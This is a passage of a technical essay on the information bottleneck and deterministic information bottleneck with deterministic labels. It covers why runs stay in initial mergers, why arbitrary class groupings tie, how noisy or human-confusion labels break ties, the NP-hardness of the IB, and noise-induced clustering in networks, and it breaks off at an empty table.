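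The square is one of many functions that work. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2019) proves that, for the IB, any increasing and strictly convex function of I(X;T) can recover the whole rising part of the frontier. It also gives the exact β for each point when the shape of the frontier is known, as it is with deterministic labels.

The same calculation applies to the DIB's diagonal. For a penalty βu(H(T)), the optimal entropy is where the slope of u equals 1/β. If u(H(T)) = exp(ηH(T)), the slope at zero is η rather than 0, so a single cluster does become optimal once β reaches 1/η.

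Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues also suggest a very steep exponential penalty centered on a chosen level of compression, which gives nearly that level over a wide range of β. This suits the IB, whose frontier is continuous, but in the DIB such a steep penalty works almost like a cap, so it would bring back solutions that split a class.

### Why a run can stay in the merger it starts from

Knowing the optimum does not mean that the DIB algorithm will reach it. With deterministic labels the divergence in the assignment rule has a simple form. For an input of class y,

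D(p(y|x)‖q(y|t)) = log₂ (1/q(y|t))

where q(y|t) is the share of cluster t that belongs to class y. If the cluster holds no members of the class, the divergence is infinite.

Strouse and Schwab ran into the same problem of infinite divergence when they used the DIB to cluster points by location. If each point's target is its exact location, the divergence between two points at different locations is infinite, so only points at the same location are clustered together. They fixed this by blurring the locations so that neighboring points overlapped, but class labels are not normally blurred in this way.

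Every union-of-classes clustering is a fixed point of the algorithm. Each class lies entirely within one cluster, so its members have infinite divergence from every other cluster and cannot move, whatever the value of β.

For example, a run on handwritten digits might start with the even digits in one cluster and the odd digits in the other. If all digits are equally likely, this clustering gives 1 of the 3.32 bits available about the class. The run will still end with the same two clusters, and anyone who sees only the result might think the split came from the algorithm rather than the starting clusters.

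Other starting points lead to a fixed point after one round. All members of a class have the same s(x,t), so they all move to the same cluster in that round, provided that the program breaks ties in a fixed order. Each cluster is then a union of classes.

This first round can merge classes by accident. Take eight equally likely images, two from each of the classes a, b, c and d, with β = 1/2 and these four starting clusters:

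- one image of a and one of b
- the other image of a, the other image of b and one of c
- the other image of c
- both images of d

For classes a and b, s is −2.00 in the first cluster and −2.29 in the second, so all four images go to the first. Both images of c go to the third cluster, where s is −1.5, and the d images stay where they are. The second cluster is now empty and will remain so. The score has risen from 0.20 to 0.75, but the class copy would score 1, and the run cannot separate a from b again.

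If each input starts in its own cluster, as in Strouse and Schwab's work, and a fixed rule breaks ties, the run reaches the class copy in one round. Every cluster of the right class fits an input perfectly, so the input joins the largest of them. If they are all the same size, the tie rule sends the whole class to the same one. If the program instead leaves tied inputs where they are, equally likely inputs never move. The many random starts that Costa and colleagues use also lead to the class copy if at least one run keeps all the classes apart.

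The merging step that Strouse and Schwab added later cannot undo a bad merger, because that requires splitting a cluster. Merging two clusters that are each a union of classes lowers I(Y;T) and H(T) by the same amount, so it reduces the score when β is below 1 and improves it when β is above 1. When β is above 1, the added step correctly leads to a single cluster, while the basic algorithm would remain at the class copy.

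A little label noise makes the divergences finite but barely changes the clustering. Suppose label smoothing moves 10% of the probability to the three wrong classes. The divergence between an image and another class's cluster is then 4.12 bits, so at β = 1/2 an image would leave its own class's cluster only for one about 300 times as large. Two merged classes would also stay merged, because only an empty cluster could take one of them without mixing it with other classes.

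## Why arbitrary groupings of classes score as well as meaningful ones

Once a run has merged two classes it cannot separate them, so it matters which classes it merges. But when labels are deterministic and each cluster is a union of whole classes, the score depends only on the cluster sizes. Merging two breeds of dog can therefore score the same as merging one of those breeds with teapots.

### Equal cluster sizes give equal scores

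If two union-of-classes clusterings, T and T′, have clusters of the same sizes, measured as shares of the data, then H(T) = H(T′), I(Y;T) = I(Y;T′) and I(X;T) = I(X;T′).

This follows from the equality H(T) = I(Y;T) = I(X;T), proved in the previous section. All three measures equal

Σ q(t) log₂ (1/q(t))

This sum contains the cluster sizes q(t) and nothing else, so it is the same for T′.

Any objective built from these three measures gives T and T′ the same score, whatever β is. That includes the IB, the DIB, the version with squared entropy and the version with a cap on entropy.

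Kolchinsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with border collies, golden retrievers, teapots and coffeepots. If the four classes are equally common, there are three ways to sort them into two pairs:

- dogs in one cluster and pots in the other
- collies with teapots, and retrievers with coffeepots
- collies with coffeepots, and retrievers with teapots

In every case, each cluster holds half the pictures, so the clustering has 1 bit of entropy and gives 1 bit of information about the class. Only the split into dogs and pots would make sense to a person.

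Suppose a cluster contains collies and retrievers, and someone swaps the labels "retriever" and "teapot" throughout the data without changing the clusters. According to the labels, the cluster now contains collies and teapots, but the clustering's score is the same. Entropy and mutual information depend only on the entries in the table of probabilities for classes and clusters, and the swap changes only the table's headings.

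The ties don't affect the ordinary DIB when β is strictly between 0 and 1, because its best solution is the class copy, which merges no classes. They matter when something forces classes to merge, such as a limit on the number of clusters, the squared objective or a poor starting point.

### How many groupings tie

The number of ties grows quickly with the number of classes. Ten classes can form three clusters in 9,330 ways. If the classes are equally common, these have only eight different scores, one for each combination of cluster sizes:

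| Classes per cluster | Number of groupings | H(T) = I(Y;T) = I(X;T), in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 1 | 45 | 0.922 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 360 | 1.157 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 840 | 1.295 |
| 5, 4, 1 | 1,260 | 1.361 |
| 6, 2, 2 | 630 | 1.371 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 2,520 | 1.485 |
| 4, 4, 2 | 1,575 | 1.522 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 2,100 | 1.571 |

Each of the 45 groupings in the top row has a different pair of classes standing alone while the other eight share a cluster. Kolchinsky and colleagues found clusters of these sizes in a network trained on handwritten digits. If all digits are equally common, the objective would score the grouping the same if any other two digits stood alone instead of the two in their network.

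Without a limit on the number of clusters, the 115,975 groupings of ten classes have only 40 different scores. Some groupings tie even though their cluster sizes differ. For example, a grouping with four classes in one cluster and the other six on their own has an entropy of 2.52 bits, and so does a grouping with four pairs and two classes on their own.

Tan and colleagues found a similar tie in the two 16-element algebraic groups mentioned earlier. The order of multiplication matters in one group, which consists of matrices, but not in the other, which consists of numbers multiplied modulo 40. The two groups nevertheless had identical frontiers, so even the entire frontier was not enough to tell which group the data came from. Tan and colleagues explain that both groups have subgroups of the same sizes, and that the entropy and the prediction don't depend on other details of the group.

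### Unequal class sizes

Real classes are rarely exactly equal in size, which breaks many of the ties, but only according to class frequency. Suppose 40% of the pictures show collies, 30% retrievers, 20% teapots and 10% coffeepots. Sorting them into dogs and pots gives a 70/30 split and 0.881 bits. Grouping collies with teapots gives a 60/40 split and 0.971 bits, and grouping collies with coffeepots gives an even split and 1 bit.

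For β between 0 and 1, a union-of-classes clustering scores (1 − β) H(T), so the highest-scoring of the three pairings is the one with the largest H(T), which here groups collies with coffeepots. If the dataset instead had 10% retrievers and 30% coffeepots, dogs and pots would each make up half of it, and grouping dogs with dogs and pots with pots would score highest, even though retrievers would look no more like collies than before.

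The squared objective can be tuned to favor the sensible pairing. At β = 0.567 its ideal entropy is 0.881 bits, the entropy of the split into dogs and pots. But choosing that β requires knowing the desired grouping, and another grouping would still tie with it. Retrievers make up 30% of the pictures, so separating them from everything else also gives a 70/30 split.

### Two kinds of missing information

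There are two things that someone might hope to learn from a cluster and can't learn from a union-of-classes clustering.

The cluster number doesn't record how pictures of the same class differ. A sleeping collie and a running collie always get the same number, so the within-class information I(X;T|Y) is zero. This is true even of the class copy, where each class has its own cluster.

The cluster number also doesn't show which classes resemble each other. This problem arises only when classes merge. The number then shows which classes are together, but sharing a cluster is not evidence that they are alike.

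I(X;T) can be positive despite both gaps. Anyone who knows that cluster 1 contains the collies and teapots can rule out half of the pictures when they see the number 1, so they gain 1 bit of information about the input.

The size of I(X;T) doesn't show which kind of information a summary holds. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, prove that encoders with the same I(X;T) can differ in how much they retain about variation within a group of labels. In the earlier example of eight images, two from each of four classes, one summary could give the class. Another could give only which of two pairs of classes the image belongs to, and whether it is the first or second image of its class. Both summaries hold 2 bits of information about the input, but 1 bit of the second is within-class information, while all of the first concerns the label.

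Zhang and colleagues split I(X;T) using a variable C that assigns each label to a broader group:

I(X;T) = I(C;T) + I(X;T|C)

With C set to "dog" or "pot", the split separates two pairings that otherwise tie:

| Summary T | I(X;T) | Information about dog or pot | Remaining information about the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs / pots | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Collies and teapots / retrievers and coffeepots | 1 | 0 | 1 |
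| The class | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues use this split in training by adding a penalty on information beyond C to the usual penalty on all information about the input. They had medical images in mind, where much of the variation comes from how a scan was made or from the individual patient. In the example with dogs and pots, the extra penalty would make the sensible pairing score higher than the other two. However, someone has to supply C, which already groups collies with retrievers.

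The remaining information may also be useful. For the class copy in the table, it is the breed of dog or the type of pot. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that information beyond C is not always a nuisance. The amount of it only sets an upper limit on the nuisance information in a summary, and only under further assumptions.

### The IB has an optimum that groups nothing

In the DIB, intermediate levels of compression at least involve real groupings of classes. In the IB, they need not. The previous section described a mixture that follows the IB's frontier all the way up to the class copy. It uses a coin toss to report either the class, with probability α, or a constant, so that

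I(Y;T) = I(X;T) = αH(Y)

For four equally common classes and α = 1/2, the mixture has 1 bit of information about the class and 1 bit about the input. The three pairings have the same amounts, so the IB objective gives the mixture the same score as the split into dogs and pots. But the mixture identifies the class of half the pictures perfectly and gives no information about the rest, rather than grouping dogs together.

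The DIB does distinguish them, because it also charges for the coin toss. The mixture's entropy is

H(T) = αH(Y) + h(α)

where h(α) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability α. At α = 1/2 this is 1 + 1 = 2 bits, twice the entropy of a pairing. The mixture's DIB score is 1 − 2β, against 1 − β for each pairing. It has the same entropy as the class copy but only half of its information about the class.

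Kolchinsky and colleagues consider the mixture an uninteresting solution. It only interpolates between two trivial summaries, one that copies the class and one that discards everything, so a summary can reach the IB's frontier without finding structure in the data. The DIB rules out the mixture, but the ties among groupings remain.

### Mutual information ignores where the clusters are

The results so far concern which classes share a cluster. In a neural network, clusters also have positions, and it matters whether a later layer can easily separate them. Mutual information doesn't measure this either.

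A one-to-one recoding of T, which gives each value its own new value, leaves I(X;T) and I(Y;T) unchanged because anyone who knows the code can translate back. For discrete summaries, it also leaves H(T) unchanged.

*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) shows what this means for classifiers. Its example has two classes and a two-dimensional input that falls into one of four separate regions. The classes alternate from region to region, and the class depends only on the input's horizontal position.

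Suppose two networks each reduce the input to a single number. In the first, a threshold at 1/2 separates the classes. In the second, the number still determines the class, but recovering it takes a more complicated rule. Both networks get the same information bottleneck (IB) score. If the inputs are split equally among four regions, thresholding the output at 1/2 gives 1 bit of information about the class for the first network and none for the second.

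Their second example concerns robustness. Inputs of one class lie on the left half of a square's bottom edge, and inputs of the other class lie on the upper half of its left edge. One network adds the two coordinates, which leaves almost no gap between the classes, so a little noise can push an input across the threshold. Another network uses only the height, which leaves a gap of nearly 1/2. The IB objective again gives both networks the same score.

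Amjad and Geiger also describe two networks that give the same output for every input that can occur in the data. The output of one network changes abruptly just outside the data, so slightly distorted inputs can produce very different outputs. No measure computed from the original data and outputs could reveal this difference between the networks, whether or not it used mutual information.

Replacing the IB with the DIB doesn't help, since I(X;T) equals H(T) in a network without noise. Amjad and Geiger suggest several changes that do, such as adding noise to the layer. If clusters from different classes are close together, the noise blurs them and I(Y;T) falls, so a layout with well-separated classes can score higher. Another change is to measure information only after applying a simple decision rule, such as the threshold at 1/2. The simple network then scores higher in the four-region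 example, but the robust network still doesn't score higher in the square example.

Experiments with trained encoders also found that the amount of information a representation preserves does not determine how useful it is. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning (2019)* tested invertible encoders, which preserve all the information whatever their weights, because the input can always be recovered exactly from the output. When these encoders were trained to maximize an estimate of mutual information, classification accuracy rose even though the true mutual information could not. The paper also describes an invertible encoder trained to make classification hard. A linear classifier performed significantly worse on its output than on the raw pixels.

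*Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) counts only information that a chosen type of classifier can extract, in both terms of the objective. This later method is also abbreviated DIB, but it is different from the deterministic information bottleneck. If the chosen type is linear classifiers, for example, a representation counts as informative about the label only to the extent that a linear classifier can predict the label from it. The compression term measures how well such classifiers can learn arbitrary labels for examples of the same class.

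This deals with the recoding problem, because tangling up the classes now lowers the score, but not with the grouping problem. The ideal representation of Dubois and colleagues makes examples of the same class indistinguishable to the chosen classifiers, but it doesn't require collies to be near retrievers. If collies, retrievers, teapots and coffeepots are equally common and each class occupies one point, swapping the retriever and teapot points doesn't change the difficulty of a linear classifier's task.

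The two problems arise because mutual information stays the same when the values of T or the classes are renamed. Renaming the values of T can change the layout of the clusters, and renaming the classes can change which classes are grouped together. Limiting the classifier removes the freedom to rename the values of T but still allows the classes to be renamed.

### Nearly deterministic labels

All the ties above assume deterministic labels. For nearly deterministic ones, Kolchinsky and colleagues prove a bound for the IB's mixture. Its prediction falls short of the best possible at the same level of compression by at most

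γ = −3ε log₂ ε + 5ε log₂ |Y|

where |Y| is the number of classes. The quantity ε measures how far the joint distribution of inputs and labels is from a deterministic one. It adds up the absolute differences between the two distributions, so it is twice the probability that a label differs from the deterministic one. The bound applies for ε up to 1/2.

A direct calculation gives a tighter limit. Let f(X) be the deterministic label, and let the mixture report f(X) with probability α. Then I(X;T) = αH(f(X)), and I(Y;T) = αI(Y;f(X)). The difference between them is αH(f(X)|Y), the uncertainty about the deterministic label that remains when one knows the actual label. No summary can have I(Y;T) above I(X;T), so the mixture can't be further than this from the frontier. Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits uncertainty in terms of the error rate, gives

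H(f(X)|Y) ≤ h(δ) + δ log₂ (|Y| − 1)

where δ = ε/2 is the share of labels that differ.

For ten equally common classes, whose labels have 3.32 bits of entropy, the limits are as follows:

| ε | Labels that differ | γ, in bits | Direct limit at α = 1, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05% | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 2.66 | 0.44 |

In nats, γ is about 0.03, 0.25 and 1.8, compared with 2.3 for the entropy of the labels. At ε = 0.1, γ is a very weak limit, because it allows a loss of 80% of the available information. The direct limit shows that the mixture is still fairly close to optimal even then. With 5% of labels changed, the mixture loses at most 0.44 bits, and less if α is below 1.

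The direct limit also applies to groupings of the deterministic labels. Two groupings with equal cluster sizes still have equal entropy, and their information about the actual label differs by at most H(f(X)|Y). So a small amount of label noise can create only a small difference between a sensible grouping and an arbitrary one. The difference favors the sensible grouping if the errors mostly confuse similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, but they may not.

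Even a small difference between groupings can break a tie when looking for an exact optimum. In practice, though, errors in estimating information or training a network may easily be larger than that difference.

### Could the best solution still be a meaningful one?

Kolchinsky and colleagues acknowledge that the existence of uninteresting optima doesn't rule out interesting ones. The split into dogs and pots is on the frontier of both the IB and the DIB, so a method that optimizes either could find it.

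The objective gives no reason to expect a meaningful grouping. Four equally common classes can be paired in three ways, one of which is sensible. Ten equally common classes can be paired in 945 ways, all with the same score. If the ten classes formed five natural pairs, an algorithm that chose a pairing at random would find them about once in a thousand runs.

Real algorithms don't choose at random among groupings with the same score. It may be easier for a network to learn to put collies with retrievers because the pictures have similar shapes and textures, and a search may start closer to one solution than to another. So a sensible grouping could well emerge more often than chance would suggest. But this would be due to the network or the search, because the objective gives the other groupings the same score. The fact that a grouping is optimal therefore doesn't show that it is meaningful.

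Kolchinsky and colleagues conclude that finding meaningful groups requires some measure of similarity between classes. Under such a measure, mistaking a collie for a retriever could count as a smaller error than mistaking it for a teapot. Entropy and mutual information treat both errors alike unless the probabilities reflect the resemblance.

The objective also has no term for similarity between inputs. Tan and colleagues grouped 30 ranges of hue by how well they predicted 18 kinds of object, such as apples and bananas, in photographs. Neighboring hues look alike to a person, but Tan and colleagues warn that the DIB is as likely to merge distant hues as close ones. Hue was also a poor predictor of the object, giving at most about 0.12 bits of information. Their first few color groups were nonetheless broadly reddish purples, greens and blues. Any such order has to come from the data on which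 hues go with which objects.

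## Targets that carry similarities, and the clusters they produce

A deterministic label gives only a picture's class, but many targets also contain information about which other classes the picture resembles. If annotators sometimes label a collie as a retriever but never as a teapot, their labels are evidence that collies and retrievers are alike, and a bottleneck that has to predict those labels can use that evidence.

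### Sensible mistakes break the ties

In the example with four equally common classes, annotators might swap each label for its sibling 10% of the time, confusing collies with retrievers and teapots with coffeepots. The clusters would still group pictures by their true class.

With dogs in one cluster and pots in the other, a swap never moves a label across the boundary. The label still determines the cluster, so this pairing keeps its 1 bit of information about the label. If collies are instead grouped with teapots and retrievers with coffeepots, a picture labeled "collie" shows a collie 90% of the time and a retriever, which is in the other cluster, 10% of the time. The label then leaves h(0.1) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the cluster, where h is the entropy of a biased coin, so this pairing gives 0.531 bits. The third pairing also gives 0.531 bits. All three have an entropy of 1 bit,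 so the dogs-and-pots split scores highest of the three at every β.

The gap between the pairings is h(δ), where δ is the swap rate. The previous section gave an upper limit on how far label noise can separate two groupings with equal cluster sizes, and sibling swaps reach that limit.

Adjusting β can now also select the sensible pairing. Starting from the class copy, merging collies with retrievers reduces entropy by half a bit and loses 0.27 bits of information about the label. Merging collies with teapots reduces entropy by the same amount but loses half a bit of information. The first merger therefore improves the objective once β exceeds 0.531, and the second only once β exceeds 1. Between those values, the best clustering is dogs and pots, and the curve of optimal solutions has a kink at that clustering, which it never has with deterministic labels.

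| Labels swapped | I(Y;T), dogs / pots | I(Y;T), mixed pairing | β for which dogs / pots is best | Kink angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.531 | 0.531 to 1 | 17° |
| 1% | 1 | 0.919 | 0.919 to 1 | 2.4° |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 to 1 | 0.3° |
| None | 1 | 1 | only tied, at 1 | 0° |

At a swap rate of 0.1% the sensible pairing still wins an exact calculation, but only by 0.011 bits.

The search can also miss the sensible pairing. At β = 0.75 the pairing scores 0.25 and the class copy scores 0.03. But the predictions for a collie diverge from those of the retriever cluster by 2.5 bits, so moving any single picture doesn't help, and the basic DIB algorithm stays at the class copy. The merging step that Strouse and Schwab added later finds the pairing in two mergers.

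### Clusters of predictions

Domb gives a geometric account of why this works. Each input x is represented by its label distribution p(y|x), which can be plotted as a point. With three classes the possible points fill a triangle, and with four they fill a tetrahedron. Each corner represents certainty about one class. At any level of compression, the best encoder depends on x only through its point. It groups nearby points, and the prediction for each cluster is the average of its members' distributions. The information the encoder loses about the label is the average divergence between each input's distribution and its cluster's.

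In the example with swapped labels, the collie and retriever pictures lie on the edge between the collie and retriever corners, each a tenth of the way from its own corner to the other. The teapot and coffeepot pictures lie on the opposite edge. Grouping the dogs together and the pots together puts each picture 0.531 bits from its cluster's average, while pairing each breed with a type of pot puts it 1 bit away. The difference is the 0.469 bits found above.

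With deterministic labels, every point lies at a corner, and all corners are equally far apart. Domb contrasts this with an ambiguous regime, in which the points spread through the interior and a coarser summary merges neighboring regions. In that regime, two inputs in the same cluster are similar in what they predict but may have nothing else in common.

Domb presents this as a synthesis of known results. The geometry describes the IB, whose clusters are soft, but it also applies to the DIB's hard clusters, because the DIB's assignment rule, like the IB's, depends on an input only through p(y|x).

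### Uniform smoothing and human confusion

Label smoothing also moves the points away from the corners, but in its usual form it gives every wrong class the same probability. Each point therefore moves the same distance toward the center of the tetrahedron, so the four points are still equally far from one another.

The ties therefore remain. Renaming the classes turns any grouping into any other with the same number of classes in each cluster. If the classes are equally frequent, renaming both the true classes and the labels leaves their joint probability table unchanged, so the two groupings have the same H(T) and I(Y;T). When smoothing spreads 10% of the probability evenly over the three wrong classes, a label falls outside the true class's cluster 6.7% of the time under every pairing, so each pairing gives 1 − h(0.067) = 0.647 bits.

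One of Domb's examples has this symmetry. Its three equally likely kinds of input have label distributions (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Although the labels are noisy, merging any two kinds loses the same amount of information about the label.

Smoothing does compress in another sense. Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, defines the summary T as a class drawn at random from the network's output probabilities. If the network is flexible enough and no input has conflicting labels, training on smoothed labels can reach the IB's frontier at any compression level of interest, because the best outputs are the smoothed labels themselves. These are the same for every input of a class, so T holds no within-class information and I(X;T) = I(Y;T). They also give every wrong class the same probability, so they don't show which classes are alike.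 Kudo found that smoothing was not necessarily optimal for the IB when inputs did have conflicting labels, which is when labels can carry similarities.

People's mistakes are less evenly spread across categories. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 human judgments, about 51 per image, of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR10, a collection of small color pictures in ten categories such as cat, dog, ship and truck. The share of people who chose each category became the image's soft label. The researchers shuffled the positions of the ten answer buttons between participants. A bottleneck groups classes by the confusions recorded in their labels, so if "cat" had always been next to "truck" on the screen, slips of the mouse would have made cats look similar to trucks.

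They then trained eight kinds of image classifier on these soft labels and on ordinary ones. With soft labels, average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set built from more distant relatives of the classes, such as zebras for the class "horse". The networks' second choices also matched people's more often, by about 5 percentage points. These classifiers had no bottleneck, so the results show that human confusions contain usable information but don't show which clusters a bottleneck would form from them.

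A further comparison suggests that such clusters need not be unions of classes. For the network VGG, the error in predicting human judgments of held-out images was 0.54 after further training on ordinary labels, 0.42 with soft labels defined for a whole category, and 0.34 with each image's own soft label. So the judgments also differ between images within a category. An obvious cat and a cat that could be mistaken for a dog have different label distributions, and a bottleneck could gain by separating them.

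It is less clear how far this carries over to other datasets. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR10 partly because its images are only 32 pixels wide and people disagree about them. They note that with sharp pictures of clearly distinct objects, people make too few errors for a small number of answers to give a useful signal. The labels are then nearly deterministic, and the advantage of a sensible grouping shrinks, as in the table above.

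### Distance as part of the target

Clustering points by location shows the same problem in a purer form, because a point's exact location is a deterministic label with one class per point. *Geometric Clustering using the Information Bottleneck method* (Still, Bialek and Bottou, 2003) pointed out that this gives infinitely many equally good solutions, and tried to choose among them by starting the algorithm from clusters whose probabilities fell off smoothly with distance from a center. The result looked like k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest cluster center. Strouse and Schwab traced this to a mistake in the algebra. The derivation applied an equation everywhere that holds only at the data points, which in effect gave the algorithm the cluster centers.

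Their own solution was the blurring mentioned earlier, which replaces each exact location with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of width s around it. The divergence between two points a distance d apart then becomes

D = d² / (2s² ln 2) bits

This is 0.72 bits for points one width apart, 2.9 bits at two widths and 72 bits at ten. Merging nearby points now loses little information about the target, because the target reflects how close they are.

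Strouse and Schwab tested this on four sets of points in a plane and used the kink angle to choose the number of clusters:

- For three equally spaced groups, the solution with three clusters had by far the largest kink over a wide range of s.
- For three groups of which two were close together, the method chose three clusters at s = 2 and two at s = 8, with little between them at s = 4.
- For five unevenly spaced groups, it chose five clusters at s = 1 and s = 2, and two at s = 8.
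- For a single group, no division into clusters stood out.

This is good evidence that the DIB can recover real groups, including how many there are, and that it doesn't find groups where none exist. But someone has to choose the measure of distance and the width s, and on the second and third datasets the answer depends on s.

Costa and colleagues extended the approach to data with thousands of features, most of them irrelevant. Their target is also blurred, and each feature has a weight that determines how much it counts toward closeness. The algorithm alternates between clustering the samples and raising the weights of features that share the most information with the clusters, within limits that push most weights to zero.

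On the 412 bladder cancer samples, it kept 94 of 18,193 genes. Its clusters scored 0.64 against the known tumor types on the adjusted Rand index, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The best competing method scored 0.73 but used every gene, and a version of k-means designed for such data scored 0.46. Fifteen of the 94 genes were already known markers of a tumor type, and four related genes that mark the bladder's lining carried nearly 40% of the total weight.

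The known tumor types were not part of the target, which makes this a stronger test than most. In simulations, the method was competitive but not the best. Its average agreement with the true clusters was 0.88, compared with 0.91 for the same version of k-means. It did better than its competitors when very few features mattered, such as 5 out of 100. For every method, Costa and colleagues chose the settings whose results best matched the true clusters, but someone looking for unknown groups has no true clusters to compare against.

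### Letters, hues and color names

Some data contain similarities without any blurring. In the earlier letter problem, Tan and colleagues also clustered all 27 characters without first merging them into ten groups. Many letters have similar successors, so p(y|x) differs only by degrees from one to another. The best clusterings separated the space from the letters and the vowels from most of the consonants, although the data contained nothing about pronunciation. Random clusterings fell far below the frontier, whereas with deterministic labels every grouping of whole classes lies on it.

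The letter q shows the effect of penalizing entropy rather than limiting the number of clusters. Because q is almost always followed by u, it predicts the next letter differently from any other letter. It is also rare, so giving it its own cluster adds little entropy, and many clusterings on the frontier do so. Under a limit on the number of clusters, q is too rare to justify a separate cluster.

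The weighted objective misses most of these clusterings, so Tan and colleagues wrote a search that looks for the whole frontier. It starts with every input in its own cluster and tries merging each pair of clusters. It always continues from results on the best frontier found so far, and continues from others with a probability that falls with their distance from that frontier. In the ten-group version of the problem, it found all 94 clusterings that an exhaustive search had found on the frontier. A greedy version that ignored everything off the best frontier so far found 88 of them, plus 3 that were not on the true frontier. K-means, applied to distances between the groups' predictions, found at most 3.

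Tan and colleagues' results for hues, described in the previous section, were weaker, even though they kept only the most evenly colored objects, about 80,000 of 800,000. The frontier had few prominent corners, so no particular number of colors stood out. They call the results inconclusive and suggest that a different task, such as judging whether a banana is ripe, might suit color words better.

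A different target gives much clearer results for color. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) treats color words as summaries. A speaker has one of 330 color chips in mind and says a word, and a listener tries to recover the color from that word. The target is a Gaussian distribution around the chip in a color space where distance reflects how different two colors look to people. Strouse and Schwab used the same kind of target for points in a plane, but this paper uses the IB, which produces soft clusters.

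Zaslavsky and colleagues compared the computed optima with the color words of American English and 110 languages from non-industrialized societies. They adjusted only β for each language. All the languages lay close to the frontier, with an average shortfall of 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an earlier theory that measures complexity by the number of common color words. The computed naming systems also resembled the real ones, with a dissimilarity of 0.18, compared with 0.47 for the earlier theory.

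As expected, these clusters contain neighboring colors, since the target was built from distances between colors. The close match with real languages is more informative, because color space can be divided into connected regions in a huge number of ways, most of which would not match how people name colors.

Neural networks can arrive at similar systems. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of networks to play a game of telling colors apart. The resulting codes balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do, but this depended on the messages being discrete. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, found that efficient, human-like systems emerged most clearly when networks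 both communicated and learned from earlier networks. In *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, the similarity between colors here too comes from the task, because the speaker network receives each color with Gaussian noise added and can mistake it for its neighbors but rarely for a distant color.

### Overlapping predictions make the problem hard

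Targets that carry similarities also make the best summary harder to compute. Bruno and Vaccaro prove that the IB is NP-hard for every fixed rational β between 0 and 1. An algorithm that solved every case efficiently would also give efficient solutions to many problems that most researchers believe have none.

Their proof starts from one of those problems. Given a graph, which is a set of points with lines between some of them, does it contain k points that are all joined to each other? Such a group is called a clique. Bruno and Vaccaro turn the graph into a bottleneck problem as follows:

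1. They add new points so that every line of the original graph lies in a ready-made clique of k − 1 points.
2. Each input is a line with a direction, and the target is one of its two ends, chosen by a fair coin. Lines that share an end therefore make overlapping predictions.
3. At β = 1/2, a cluster made of all the lines in a clique of j points has a cost of −½ log₂(1 − 1/j). This is 0.29 bits for three points, 0.21 for four and 0.16 for five, so larger cliques make better clusters.
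4. If the original graph has no clique of k points, the best summary reports which ready-made clique a line belongs to. If it has one, an encoder that sometimes reports the larger clique instead scores strictly higher.

Anyone who could compute the best score could therefore tell whether the clique exists.

Approximating the score has also been proved hard, but only for very small errors. For N inputs and β = 1/2, the first version of the theorem covers errors up to 1/(54 N^1.5), which is about 0.00002 bits for 100 inputs. It is still unknown whether allowing a larger error, or even a constant one, would make the problem easy. The theorem is also about the worst case. On randomly generated tables, the running time of Tan and colleagues' greedy search grew only as about the fifth power of the number of inputs.

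With deterministic labels, the IB's frontier is the diagonal and flat line described earlier, so the best value has a closed formula:

largest I(Y;T) with I(X;T) ≤ R = min{R, H(Y)}

No search is needed because the predictions for any two inputs are identical if the inputs have the same label and don't overlap at all otherwise.

Even then, finding the best hard grouping can be difficult. If only two clusters are allowed and the classes have unequal sizes, the most informative grouping is the one that splits the data most evenly. Finding it is the number partitioning problem, which is also NP-hard, but the solution shows only which class sizes add up to about half the data.

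### From small tables to networks

Small computed cases are most useful for determining what the objective rewards. The four classes show that bottleneck clusters can reflect similarity when labels are swapped, but need not when labels are exact. Small cases also provide known answers for testing an algorithm, as the 94 clusterings did.

They are much weaker evidence about what a trained network will do. One reason is that the search takes too long on large data sets. Tan and colleagues put its practical limit at about 50 inputs, and if its running time grows as the fifth power of the number of inputs, going from 30 to the 60,000 training images of MNIST would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ times as long. Another reason is that the tables usually contain the true probabilities, while a network's designers have only samples. When Tan and colleagues estimated the frontier from small samples, their estimate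 was often higher than the true one.

The tables also leave out a network's built-in tendency to treat similar pictures alike. Strouse and Schwab suggest that this tendency could make blurring the data unnecessary when the encoder is a network. Only experiments with networks can show how often it leads to sensible groupings.

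## Experiments with networks trained to compress

In a table of probabilities, a cluster is a number shared by some of the inputs, while in a hidden layer it is a group of points that lie close together. H(T) does not depend on how close they are. Networks trained to compress still form compact clusters because of the noise that researchers add to the layer to keep I(X;T) finite.

### How noise makes clusters compact

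Suppose each unit of the layer adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and two equally likely images of the same digit produce activity a distance d apart before the noise. The noisy activity then gives some information about which image the network received. Guo, Shamai and Verdú, in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, show that when a signal is weak compared with the noise, this information, measured in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), is about half the signal's variance. Two points a distance d apart have a variance of d²/4, so when d is small the information is about d²/8 nats.

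The approximation fails at larger distances, because telling two images apart never takes more than 0.693 nats, or 1 bit. The exact formula for two equally likely signals gives these values:

| Distance d | Information, in nats | d²/8 |
|---|---|---|
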